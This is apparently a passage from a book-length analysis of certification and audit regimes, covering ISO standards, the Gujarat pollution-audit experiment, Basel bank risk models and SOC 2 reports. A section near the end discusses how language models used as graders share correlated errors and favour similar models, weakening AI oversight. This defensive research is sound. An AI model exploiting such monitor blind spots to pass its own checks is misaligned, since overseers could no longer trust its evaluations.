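*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001 with a matched group that did not, in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Among surviving firms, adopters had faster growth in sales, employment, payroll and average annual earnings. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

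Certified firms could survive at a much higher rate than uncertified ones even if the certificate did nothing. Suppose half of 1,000 firms are well managed. Over five years, 10 per cent of the well-managed firms close and 30 per cent of the others do, whether or not they are certified. Of the well-managed firms, 40 per cent seek certification, compared with 10 per cent of the others.

| | Well managed | Badly managed | Closures | Closure rate |
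|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 200 | 50 | 20 + 15 = 35 | 14% |
| Not certified | 300 | 450 | 30 + 135 = 165 | 22% |

Matching removes differences that appear in the data, such as a firm's industry or size, but it cannot remove differences in managers' competence if nobody has measured them. Comparing growth rates helps a little more, because high wages that a firm already paid are not attributed to the certificate. But some firms seek a certificate because they are about to win a large customer, and their sales would have grown anyway. In other cases the customer requires the certificate, which then causes the growth by giving the firm access to a market, not by improving its products.

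The comparison of sales and pay probably has one bias against ISO 9001. If the weakest non-adopters closed, the remaining ones were stronger than average, which would make the adopters' advantage look smaller than it was.

Javorcik and Sawada found a similar pattern for ISO 9000, the family of standards that includes ISO 9001. Certification raised firms' sales, exports and employment. Profits, labour productivity and wages rose later, though the results for productivity and wages were less robust. This is roughly what one would expect if certification helped firms find customers more than it changed how they worked. Neither study measured whether the products improved.

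### Pollution under ISO 14001

Pollution is a more direct test, because firms adopt ISO 14001 to manage their effect on the environment and regulators already collect emissions data. Potoski and Prakash (2005) examined nearly 3,700 facilities regulated under the US Clean Air Act and concluded that the certified ones, as a group, complied with the law better than they would have without certification. In *Covenants with weak swords*, they analysed more than 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than the rest. The title refers to the standard's weak monitoring and sanctions, which might have let firms join and then do nothing.

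Both analyses accounted for each facility's history, which deals with the simplest selection effect, in which clean and law-abiding facilities sign up and then stay as they were. Potoski and Prakash also tried to correct for unrecorded reasons for joining. Such corrections usually depend on a factor that affects whether a facility joins but is otherwise unrelated to its pollution, and nobody can fully verify that it is unrelated. A new manager who both seeks a certificate and replaces an old furnace could still distort the result.

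Nemati, Zheng and Hu, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, list seven other studies that found no significant effect or no relationship. They point out that heavy polluters may seek a certificate to relieve public pressure and reduce inspections. Nemati (2019) adds that the US Environmental Protection Agency would reduce the penalty for a violation if the facility had an active environmental management system, such as a certified one. If dirty plants join for these reasons, a simple comparison of certified and uncertified plants makes the certificate look less useful than it is. Selection can therefore bias the estimates in either direction.

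The results may also differ because certified facilities vary in how thoroughly they implement the standard, a form of decoupling at the level of the individual plant. Research that measured this for ISO 14001 found that facilities that had implemented it thoroughly had better environmental performance than uncertified ones. Those that had implemented it poorly did not, and neither did certified facilities as a whole.

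The comparison does not prove that the standard made the thorough facilities cleaner, because managers who take a standard seriously might have cut pollution without one. Even so, a buyer who sees only the certificate cannot tell which kind of facility earned it.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues avoided selection bias by running an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. They kept the pollution limits the same but changed how auditors were assigned and paid.

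In 1996, the Gujarat High Court set up India's first third-party environmental audit scheme. Every year, certain factories that could pollute heavily must hire an approved auditor. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state pollution board in a fixed format. The safeguards looked strict. Each four-person audit team needed degrees in subjects such as environmental engineering and chemistry, and the board had to reapprove it every two years. An audit firm could serve the same factory for no more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and a factory that submitted no report could lose its water and electricity.

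Everyone involved knew that the scheme worked badly. Factories in the study's comparison group paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The board considered the reports so unreliable that it mostly reviewed them as a formality.

The researchers studied 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They chose 233 at random for a new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one. The new arrangement had four parts:

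- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings agreed with these back-checks.

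The researchers scored each auditor by subtracting the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely that pollutant's readings vary. If an auditor reported 140, the back-check found 200 and the standard deviation was 100, the score for that pollutant would be −0.6. A perfect match would score zero. The researchers then averaged the scores and paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average payment at 45,000.

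Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked factories under the old arrangement, where the auditors did not expect it. The legal limit for particles in chimney gases was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. These auditors reported that 73 per cent of factories were at 75 to 100 per cent of the limit and only 7 per cent were above it. The back-checks found 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent above the limit. The auditors appear to have invented readings low enough to pass but not so low as to attract attention.

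Taking all the pollutants together, the approximate share of readings within the legal limit was as follows.

| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old arrangement | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New arrangement | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new arrangement removed about four-fifths of the false passes. Better auditors cannot explain the improvement, because some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported higher pollution at the factories under the new one. Some dishonesty remained under the new arrangement, with auditors placing 39 per cent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with only 14 per cent in the back-checks.

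About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again at factories in both groups. It averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new arrangement. Most of the improvement was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped.

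Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, who had the most to fear from an honest report, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. When the board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases, compared with under 10 per cent for factories less than 50 per cent over the limit.

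The factories did not choose their group, so the result avoids the selection problem in the studies of certificates. Both groups had the same limits, report format and auditor qualifications. The difference in audit quality therefore came from the auditors' incentives, including the higher fee and the chance of being caught.

The experiment could not show which of the four changes mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not introduce it at random. They also warned that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors if the scheme ran longer than two years. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300.

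Two features of the Gujarat case would be hard to reproduce for a management system. First, a second inspector could measure the same chimney and get a comparable number, whereas two honest auditors may disagree about whether a firm's annual risk review was adequate. Second, the board could cut off a factory's electricity, but a firm that fails a voluntary audit usually risks losing only its certificate and the customers who insist on one.

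### The Karachi factory fire

Unannounced visits might have made a difference at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi where a fire killed more than 250 workers on 11 September 2012. *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) reported that the Italian certifier RINA had issued the factory an SA8000 certificate three weeks earlier. SA8000 is a standard for working conditions, including safety, and it too requires a management system.

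RINA (2018) maintained that the factory complied with SA8000 when auditors visited, about two months before the fire, and that conditions had changed by the time it broke out. The Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, reports that a subcontractor carried out the audit, and quotes a worker, Aleem Ahmed, who said fire extinguishers appeared only on days when auditors came. These accounts are compatible, because a factory that prepares for an announced visit can meet the standard on that day. RINA has declined to release the audit report, citing legal reasons, so outsiders cannot check what the auditors saw. A Pakistani court ruled in 2020 that the fire was arson, but this does not explain why so many people were unable to escape.

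The accreditation body for SA8000 began an investigation at once, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Q & A*. RINA reports that the body later revised the standard substantially, especially on fire safety. A stricter standard helps only if auditors see the factory operating as it normally does.

Survivors and labour groups complained in 2018 to the Italian office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* reports that, after months of mediation, RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have led to payments to the families and required it to improve its audits.

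### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Estonia's standards body, EVS, describes it in *ISO/IEC 42001* as the first international standard for AI management systems. Its ten clauses follow the same layout as ISO 9001. The first three cover scope, references and definitions, and the other seven contain the requirements. An organisation must understand its circumstances and the people its AI affects, give its leaders responsibility, plan for risks, provide resources, run its AI systems as planned, evaluate the results and improve.

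ISO/IEC 42001 has four annexes, according to the certifier DQS. Annex A lists controls, and the others explain how to use them, set out possible objectives and sources of risk, and give advice for particular sectors. There are 38 controls, according to AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001*, and they cover areas such as data, bias and suppliers. An organisation compares its own measures with this list and must justify leaving any control out.

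The housing agency from the introduction could apply for this certificate. It would have to assess how its ranking software might affect applicants, decide who is responsible for it, choose what to monitor, and keep records of all this. The auditor would check that it had done so. Kim and colleagues' assessor would also want to know whether the software really put the neediest households first. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might see evidence on this if the agency's own plan included it, but the standard sets no minimum accuracy for the ranking.

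ISO/IEC 42001 does not set a maximum rate of harmful answers for a chatbot or list dangerous capabilities to test for. It leaves technical security controls to a separate standard, ISO/IEC 27001. DQS, which sells certification, acknowledges that the certificate does not by itself show compliance with the EU's AI Act.

### Who holds the certificates

Amazon Web Services (AWS) says it was the first major cloud provider to announce accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001, in November 2024. The certificate covers four services, including Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. In November 2025, AWS passed its first surveillance audit with no findings. The certificate and audit are reasonable evidence that AWS runs a system for managing these services and that auditors found no breach in what they examined, but they are very weak evidence of how any model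 on Bedrock will respond to a particular request.

One advantage of certifying the process is that a firm's procedure for reviewing new versions of a model can stay in place as the model changes. A test result applies only to the version tested and may be out of date when the next one appears. The procedure's value depends on how demanding the review is, which the firm largely decides for itself.

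Other large companies followed quickly. AI CERTs, a training company, reports that AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft announced certificates within four months of each other, and also names Anthropic and the security firm Darktrace. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* dates Anthropic's certificate to January 2025. It attributes part of the standard's appeal to matching clauses, which let a firm that already holds an ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 27001 certificate reuse much of its management system. David gave the same kind of compatibility as a reason for QWERTY's success. This compatibility makes ISO/IEC 42001 easier for such firms to adopt, whether or not it is the best way to manage AI.

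Announcements by famous companies are a poor measure of how fast ISO/IEC 42001 is spreading. GlobalSTD's list covers 16 standards but omits it. Counts can mislead even for older standards. The ISO 9001 count rose 76 per cent in a year, from 837,978 in 2023. Because that standard is decades old, the rise more likely reflects which countries or certifiers reported than a sudden rush to certify.

Certifiers issued the first ISO/IEC 42001 certificates under the general rules for auditing management systems. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for these certifiers so that their auditors are competent to judge AI management (ISO, 2025). Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026) announced that the company was accredited by Accredia, the Italian accreditation body. Such requirements can keep out unqualified auditors, but Gujarat's auditors also needed qualifications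 and official approval, and many still filed false readings while their clients paid them.

None of the outcome studies above concerns ISO/IEC 42001. A study like Levine and Toffel's would need several years of results from certified firms and from similar firms without certificates. The large AI companies have held their certificates for about two years at most. Researchers would also need an outcome they could count the same way at every firm. California's employers had payrolls and injury claims, and Gujarat's factories had waste water that a second inspector could sample. For AI, researchers would first have to agree on which failures to count, then persuade uncertified firms to disclose theirs.

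## Bank risk models under the Basel rules

Banks produce the kind of evidence that is missing for AI management systems. A trading desk makes or loses a definite sum every day, and a borrower either repays or defaults, so researchers can compare a bank's estimate of its risk with what happened next. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, writes international rules that tie banks' safety margins to such estimates. Critics have complained that banks measure risk too much alike, and so make the same mistakes at the same time. Critics have also made the opposite complaint, that banks measure risk too differently, so each can choose a method that makes the bank look safer.

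The rules concern capital, the shareholder funding that a bank does not have to repay. A bank with €100 of loans, €92 of debt and €8 of capital can lose €8 before it owes more than it owns. The first Basel agreement, in 1988, sorted assets into groups with fixed risk weights from 0 to 100 per cent. An ordinary company loan had a weight of 100 per cent and needed €8 of capital for every €100, whether the company was thriving or nearly bankrupt. Riskier company loans earned more interest but needed no extra capital, which encouraged banks to make them.

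### Value-at-risk

Value-at-risk, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with some small probability over a set period. Suppose a bank takes the price changes from each of the last 1,000 trading days, calculates what today's portfolio would have gained or lost on each day, and ranks the results. If the tenth-largest loss is $10 million, the bank's one-day VaR at the 99 per cent level is about $10 million. The bank can expect to lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year.

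In 1996 the Basel Committee amended its agreement to require capital against trading losses, according to *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines*, a notice from the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, the American bank regulators. Banks could calculate this capital with their own VaR models if their supervisor approved. They had to hold roughly three times their ten-day VaR. By a common approximation, ten-day VaR is √10 times the one-day figure, or $32 million in this example, so the bank would need about $95 million. Supervisors also counted the days on which losses had exceeded VaR. The multiplier stayed at 3 for up to four such days and rose in steps to 4 for ten or more, which would raise this bank's requirement to $126 million.

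Value at risk (VaR) was a real advance in assurance. It reduces thousands of positions in bonds, shares and currencies to one number that a director or regulator can compare across desks. It is also a prediction that anyone with a bank's daily results can check by counting the days on which losses exceeded the VaR figure, whereas the Nimrod safety case could not be checked in this way.

But VaR leaves out a great deal. Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001) pointed out in *An Academic Response to Basel II* that a VaR of $1 million is compatible with a worst possible loss of $1.1 million or of $100 million. They also warned that the VaR of a combined portfolio can exceed the sum of its parts. Suppose each of two unconnected loans has a 0.8 per cent chance of losing $1 million. Each loan has a VaR of zero at the 99 per cent level, because the chance of a loss is below 1 per cent. The chance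 of at least one loss is 1.6 per cent, so the pair has a VaR of $1 million, but a bank that added up the separate figures would report a VaR of zero.

### When every bank has the same limit

A bank that uses VaR to control its traders sets a VaR limit and sells assets when VaR exceeds it. If daily returns follow a bell curve, the 99 per cent VaR is 2.33 times their standard deviation. A $1 billion portfolio with a standard deviation of 1 per cent then has a VaR of $23 million, which is within a limit of $25 million. If the standard deviation rises to 1.5 per cent, VaR rises to $35 million, and the bank must sell about $285 million of assets to get back under the limit.

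One bank can do this without trouble, but if twenty banks hold the same portfolio and have the same limit, they must sell $5.7 billion between them. Their sales lower prices and make them more volatile. If the standard deviation reaches 2 per cent as a result, each bank must sell about $180 million more, which may set off another round of selling.

In his prize-winning 2000 essay *Sending the herd off the cliff edge*, Avinash Persaud argued that the widespread use of risk limits was making financial crises worse. Banks already tended to buy what others were buying. Copying is an easy way to use other people's information, bankers' rewards depend on relative performance, and bankers are more likely to lose their jobs for being wrong alone than for being wrong with others. Persaud imagined a herd of banks that had bought both Korean property and British technology shares. Bad news about the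 shares pushes the banks over their risk limits, so they sell both, and two unrelated markets fall together. He wrote that, paradoxically, such a limit works well for one or two banks but endangers the system when every bank adopts it.

Daníelsson and colleagues, including Charles Goodhart, after whom Goodhart's law is named, made a similar case to the Basel Committee. They argued that banks' models treated market risk like the weather, which forecasts do not change, even though traders change market risk when they act on forecasts of it. In simulations by some of the group, VaR limits stopped the bolder firms from buying when prices fell, and this caused the collapse of some markets that would have survived without the limits.

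Their historical examples are less conclusive. In October 1998 the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days, after many banks and hedge funds had borrowed yen to buy dollar assets and then all tried to sell them. Because these traders had made the same bet, they might have sold at the same time whatever risk measure they used. Blaming a shared measure requires evidence that it made them sell when they otherwise would not have.

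### Who sold in 2008

Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, studied five large American investment banks and three large American commercial banks and found behaviour close to what Persaud had predicted. In the crisis, the firms' VaR per dollar of assets rose more than five standard deviations above its earlier level. Their leverage, the ratio of assets to capital, fell by more than five standard deviations between the second and fourth quarters of 2008. The ratio of VaR to capital barely changed, as if each firm had kept cutting its assets until its capital covered its VaR again.

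The Basel rules may not have caused this. In Adrian and Shin's explanation, the banks' lenders impose the limit because they want the chance of default to stay constant. VaR limits were probably not the only pressure to sell, since the firms' reported VaR peaked only in June 2009, about six months after the volatility implied by option prices and after the steepest fall in leverage.

Other institutions were buying. He, Khang and Krishnamurthy (2010), in *Balance Sheet Adjustments in the 2008 Crisis*, estimated how holdings of mortgage-backed and similar securities changed from the end of 2007 to early 2009. Hedge funds and securities dealers reduced their holdings by about $800 billion and insurers by about $50 billion. Commercial banks added about $550 billion, and the government and its agencies about $350 billion. These are rough figures pieced together from several sources, but the errors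 would have to be very large for commercial banks to have reduced their holdings.

Funding explains much of the difference. Hedge funds and dealers borrowed against their securities, and lenders made them pay a growing share of each purchase with their own money. For one highly rated type of mortgage security, that share rose from 10 per cent in 2007 to 40 per cent in early 2009, which cut the amount a fund could hold with $10 million of its own money from $100 million to $25 million. Commercial banks had insured deposits and could issue government-guaranteed bonds. In 2008 the hedge funds sold and the commercial banks bought, whereas Persaud had hoped that lightly regulated investors such as hedge funds would buy when banks had to sell.

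A shared method also did harm in a less dramatic way. In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) compared daily value-at-risk (VaR) with daily profits and losses at five large American banks. Before the financial crisis, the banks were too cautious. Their VaR was roughly twice the loss it was supposed to represent, and losses hardly ever exceeded it. Almost all such breaches came during the crisis, in clusters. The consultancy McKinsey reported that many banks had more than 30 breaches in 2007–08, when three to five would have been normal.

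The five banks' VaRs did move together in the crisis, as the herding argument requires, but O'Brien and Szerszen attributed this mostly to how slowly the VaRs responded. The banks relied on one to five years of past prices, so calm years diluted the new turmoil and every bank's VaR was still rising slowly long after the turmoil began. A better method was available. A statistical model that used only the banks' own past profits and losses, and gave more weight to recent volatility, had fewer breaches, and they did not cluster. The evidence that VaR caused herding is therefore mixed, but there is strong evidence that large banks were late to see the same danger for the same reason.

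### German banks' estimates of default

In 2007 Basel II, the second Basel agreement, extended the use of banks' own models to ordinary loans. Under the internal ratings-based approach, a bank estimated each borrower's probability of default within a year, and a formula converted this into a risk weight. In the advanced version, the bank also estimated how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted. Supervisors had to approve every model, and the bank had to have already used it for at least three years. Banks that did not want the expense of modelling could keep fixed risk weights.

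Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested the results of model-based regulation with German central bank records of individual loans. Of 1,603 banks, 45 adopted the new approach, moving their loans over one portfolio at a time as supervisors approved the models. For several years, the same bank had to estimate default probabilities for both the loans it had moved and those it had not, but its estimates affected capital requirements only for the loans it had moved.

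| Loans at the 45 banks, 2008–12 | Average predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate affects capital | 1.76% | 2.59% |
| Estimate does not affect capital | 2.62% | 2.17% |

The gap was widest in 2008, when banks predicted that 1.53 per cent of the first group would default and 3.05 per cent did. The recession cannot fully explain this, because predictions for the second group were about right that year and too pessimistic afterwards. Differences between borrowers cannot fully explain it either, because when one company borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, the bank whose capital depended on the estimate put the probability of default 22 to 29 per cent lower than the other bank did.

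The errors were largest where they saved the most capital. The formula is steepest for safe borrowers, so slightly understating a low default probability reduces the capital requirement a lot. Among the quarter of loans they rated safest, banks predicted that 0.06 per cent would default, but 0.53 per cent did. For an unsecured loan of €100 in that group, the predicted rate implied €1.90 of capital and the actual rate €6.10. Behn and colleagues calculated that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76 per cent more, if they had used actual default rates for all the model-based loans.

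Banks seem to have known that these loans were risky, since they charged an average of 8.8 per cent interest on them and 7.9 per cent on the others. Yet Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud, and they found no sign that banks lowered their estimates for existing borrowers once a portfolio moved to the new approach. Estimates for new loans did get worse, understating defaults by about a percentage point more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before. A loan officer who hears that a client's best manager is leaving can choose whether to record it, and the rules had given the bank a reason to leave it out.

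The approved models were slightly better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default. A supervisor who checked only whether a model ranked borrowers correctly would have passed them, even though they underestimated the overall level of risk. This is an example of Goodhart's law in a system with expert assessors, years of data and a measurable outcome.

Banks also understated the risk on their trading desks, and did so most when they had the least capital to absorb a loss. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2014) found that when a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had three times as many VaR breaches in the following quarter.

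### One portfolio, fifteen answers

If banks can skew their estimates, two banks with the same assets may report different risks. The Basel Committee tested this by having 15 international banks run their models on the same hypothetical portfolios. Its *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk*, published in January 2013, found that the results varied considerably. A second exercise broadly confirmed this and found that results typically varied more for more complex positions. The Committee cautioned that hypothetical portfolios show how much results could differ, but not how much they do differ for the assets banks hold.

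Disagreement between models does not alone prove gaming. One honest modeller may use a single year of prices because markets have changed, while another uses five because a single year is too short to include a crisis. But an outsider sees only the two totals and cannot tell whether a modeller chose the period for a sound reason or because it gave a convenient result.

The Committee responded by limiting how freely banks could model their risks. Its 2017 reforms set minimum values for banks' estimates of default, tightened the rules for producing those estimates, and introduced an output floor. Under the floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 per cent of what the standard weights would give. If the standard weights give €100 billion and the bank's models give €50 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. At 8 per cent, its capital requirement rises from €4 billion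 to €5.8 billion.

For trading, the Committee also decided to replace VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss on days when losses pass the threshold. This addresses the complaint that VaR ignores the size of those losses, but it does not make the estimate reliable. When O'Brien and Szerszen calculated expected shortfall from the banks' past results, it too was below the average loss on such days during the crisis.

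### The arithmetic of a second check

The two complaints about bank models can both be right, because the value of having different methods depends on how people combine them. Suppose two checks each miss 20 per cent of hazards, and a system must pass both. The correlation between their misses, written ρ, is 0 if the checks are unrelated and 1 if they always miss the same hazards. With p as the rate at which each check misses, the chance that both miss a given hazard is

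p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

| Relation between the checks | Calculation | Hazards that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.04 + 0 | 4% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 | 12% |
| The same check twice | 0.04 + 0.16 | 20% |

A correlation of 0.5 between two checks halves the benefit of the second. A less accurate second check can therefore be the better choice if it is independent of the first. For example, if the first check misses 20 per cent of hazards and an independent second check misses 50 per cent, together they miss only 10 per cent. That is fewer than with a far more accurate second check that has a correlation of 0.5 with the first.

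The result reverses if the firm may choose which check to pass. A hazard then gets through whenever either check misses it, provided the firm can find out which one does. If the two checks are independent and each misses 20 per cent of hazards, 36 per cent get through (1 − 0.8²), compared with 20 per cent under a single compulsory check. Using several methods therefore protects the public when a system must satisfy all of them, but letting the firm choose among them makes it easier to get a hazardous system approved. Basel II was closer to letting the firm choose, since each bank built the model that set its own capital. The output floor moves the rules towards requiring several checks by adding a cruder calculation that the bank does not control.

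Correlation between firms matters too. If ten banks use independent methods that each miss a given danger 20 per cent of the time, an average of two banks will miss it, and the chance that all ten do is about one in ten million. If they share one method, the average is still two, but the chance that all ten miss it is 20 per cent. A supervisor who examined each bank separately would see no difference between the two systems. The difference may not matter much when considering a single bank's failure, but it matters for the whole system because governments and healthy banks can rescue two banks far more easily than ten.

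### Sharing an algorithm, and models that grade models

Monoculture can do harm even without a crisis or a falling market. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, a 2021 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, shows this with a model in which two firms take turns hiring from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank candidates using its own recruiters or a more accurate algorithm available to both. Each may do better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two firms together may hire worse people than if both had kept their recruiters.

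This is because the second firm gets no independent opinion. If the algorithm wrongly ranks the best candidate third, both firms pass her over, whereas the second firm's own recruiters might have noticed her. The loss is not inevitable, because a sufficiently accurate algorithm is worth sharing. But no firm has a reason to consider the loss when deciding whether to use the algorithm, much as no bank in Persaud's argument has a reason to consider how its sales affect other banks.

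Language models raise the same problem for AI assurance, because developers and evaluators often use one model to grade another's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

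Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions and gets 100 wrong, and a grader without an answer key would also get 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 10 questions and choose the same wrong answer on about 3 of those, so the grader approves 3 wrong answers. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 55 questions, and if they choose the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of those, the grader approves 33. The grader then misses about ten times as many errors, although its own accuracy is the same. The correlation of 0.5 is only an assumption.

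Shashwat Goel, Joschka Strüber and colleagues found a related bias in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also from 2025. Models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for differences in ability. Models' mistakes also became more alike as the models improved. Both studies predate current models, which make fewer errors on such tests, so the exact rates will have changed.

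Using a grader from a different company is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears. Adding a different kind of check would help more, such as running the code a model has written or having a specialist examine a sample of the answers the grader approved. Even running the code adds little if a similar model wrote the tests.

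## SOC 2 reports and the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents

The Basel Committee could give 15 banks the same portfolio and compare their answers, but a company that buys software usually sees one supplier's assurance report at a time. It can't tell whether hundreds of other suppliers have almost the same report. In the United States, that report is normally a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on how well a supplier protects its customers' data.

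In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged that the start-up Delve had produced hundreds of SOC 2 reports from a template, with the accountants' conclusions already filled in (DeepDelver, 2026). Delve denies the allegation. Seven months later the professional body behind SOC 2 announced that it would link SOC 2 reports to AIUC-1, a new standard for AI agents. AI companies may soon be proving their safety in the same market as SOC 2 reports, through some of the same firms.

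### How a voluntary report became a condition of sale

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) introduced System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports in 2011, as companies were handing more of their work to outside firms. A hospital that sends its payroll to a software company, for example, cannot easily inspect that company's servers. With SOC 2, one accountant examines the supplier and all its customers can read the result. AWS's *Fall 2025 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* describes reports that cover 185 services over 12 months, which customers can download.

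SOC 2 is voluntary, but large buyers write it into their contracts. AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki called it a "market imperative" in an April 2026 Journal of Accountancy podcast, *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. She has an interest in that view, since the AICPA owns the SOC trademarks and its members do the audits. But DeepDelver, who has no such interest, agrees that large firms expect a recent SOC 2 audit from practically every technology company that sells to them.

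Suppliers often advertise that they are "SOC 2 certified". Pawlicki objects to the term because SOC 2 is an attestation, which only a licensed accountant may sign, and gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. A badge also doesn't show what the accountant examined. The AICPA's criteria cover security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and whether the system processes data correctly, and a supplier may choose any combination of the five. A payroll company could have an excellent security report that doesn't cover whether it pays people the right amount.

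### From the criteria to the buyer's files

Suppose the payroll company wants a report on security. It describes its system in writing and lists its controls, the measures it says it takes, such as cancelling a departing employee's access within one working day. It chooses these controls to meet the goals set by the criteria. Cherry Bekaert, an accounting firm that sells these reports, says a Type 1 report covers the accuracy of the description and the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period.

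The accountant then considers what could go wrong at this particular company. Payroll data attracts thieves, and a company with high staff turnover has many old accounts that someone could misuse, so she tests the access control thoroughly. If 60 people left during the period, she might take 25 of them and compare the day each one left with the day the account closed. If the company forgot to close six of the 60 accounts, a sample of 25 has a 97 per cent chance of including at least one of the six, compared with 68 per cent for a sample of 10. The right sample size depends on the number of leavers and on how much harm an open account could do, so an accountant who uses the same size for every client has skipped part of the judgement the work requires.

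The auditor cannot test some controls because the company had no occasion to use them. If it had no security incidents, for example, she cannot see how it responds to one, and she records that she could not test the control.

The finished report has five parts, which DeepDelver sets out as follows.

| Part | Contents | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's report | The scope of the work and the opinion | The accountant |
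| Management's assertion | A signed promise that the company's statements are accurate | The company |
| System description | The product, the suppliers it depends on and the security measures | The company |
| Controls and tests | Each control, how the accountant tested it and what she found | The company lists the controls, and the accountant writes the rest |
| Other information | Anything else, such as why a control failed | The company |

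The company sends the report to the hospital in confidence, because the AICPA restricts SOC 2 reports to readers who know enough about the service to understand them. A careful reader would go straight to the fourth part, look for failed tests and ask whether they matter to a hospital. DeepDelver's employer found that quite a few large customers never open the report and "just tick some internal box". Others asked for the supporting documents.

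### Fast, cheap and alike

In February 2026, several weeks before the Delve allegations became widely known, the AICPA's own magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, described a decline. According to its article *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, dozens of software companies now sell tools that help clients prepare for an examination. The better tools connect to a client's systems and collect evidence automatically, so clients don't have to send the accountant screenshots. But some vendors promise a result in weeks or even hours. Because most vendors are not accounting firms and cannot sign a report, some refer their clients to networks of accounting firms, often small ones and sometimes with overseas operations. Their marketing sometimes alludes to thousands of reports a year.

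If three examiners each work 1,800 hours a year and their firm signs 600 reports in that time, they have only nine hours per client to understand its systems, choose and test samples, and write the report.

Terry O'Brien, a director at the assessment firm Schellman, told the magazine that any five reports from such a firm are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". Sean Linton, an audit partner who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, said mid-sized accounting firms face intense fee pressure. Both men work for firms that compete with the cheap providers, so they would probably complain even if the cheap reports were adequate. The vendors reply that they have made SOC 2 more accessible, which benefits start-ups that cannot sell anything without a report. Nobody in the article estimates how many reports are poor, and Pawlicki says most service organisations hire credible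 firms.

The contracts between vendors and accountants are better evidence of how the pressure works. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, an ethics article from April 2026, lists terms that could compromise an accountant. A vendor may sell the software and the examination as one package and set the accountant's fee. It may impose a deadline, sit in on her discussions with the client, or charge her for access to evidence she needs. A clause against disparaging the vendor could keep her from telling a client about a problem.

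In Gujarat, each factory chose its own auditor, so an honest auditor risked losing that factory's business. A software vendor can send an accounting firm hundreds of clients, or stop sending them. An accountant who fails one of these clients may risk the rest of her income.

### Reading five reports side by side

Licensed accountants who sign SOC 2 reports must undergo peer review, in which another accountant examines a sample of a firm's work. A reviewer who opened only one file would see a tidy report with a risk assessment, samples and conclusions, and would have no way to tell from it that the next client's file was the same.

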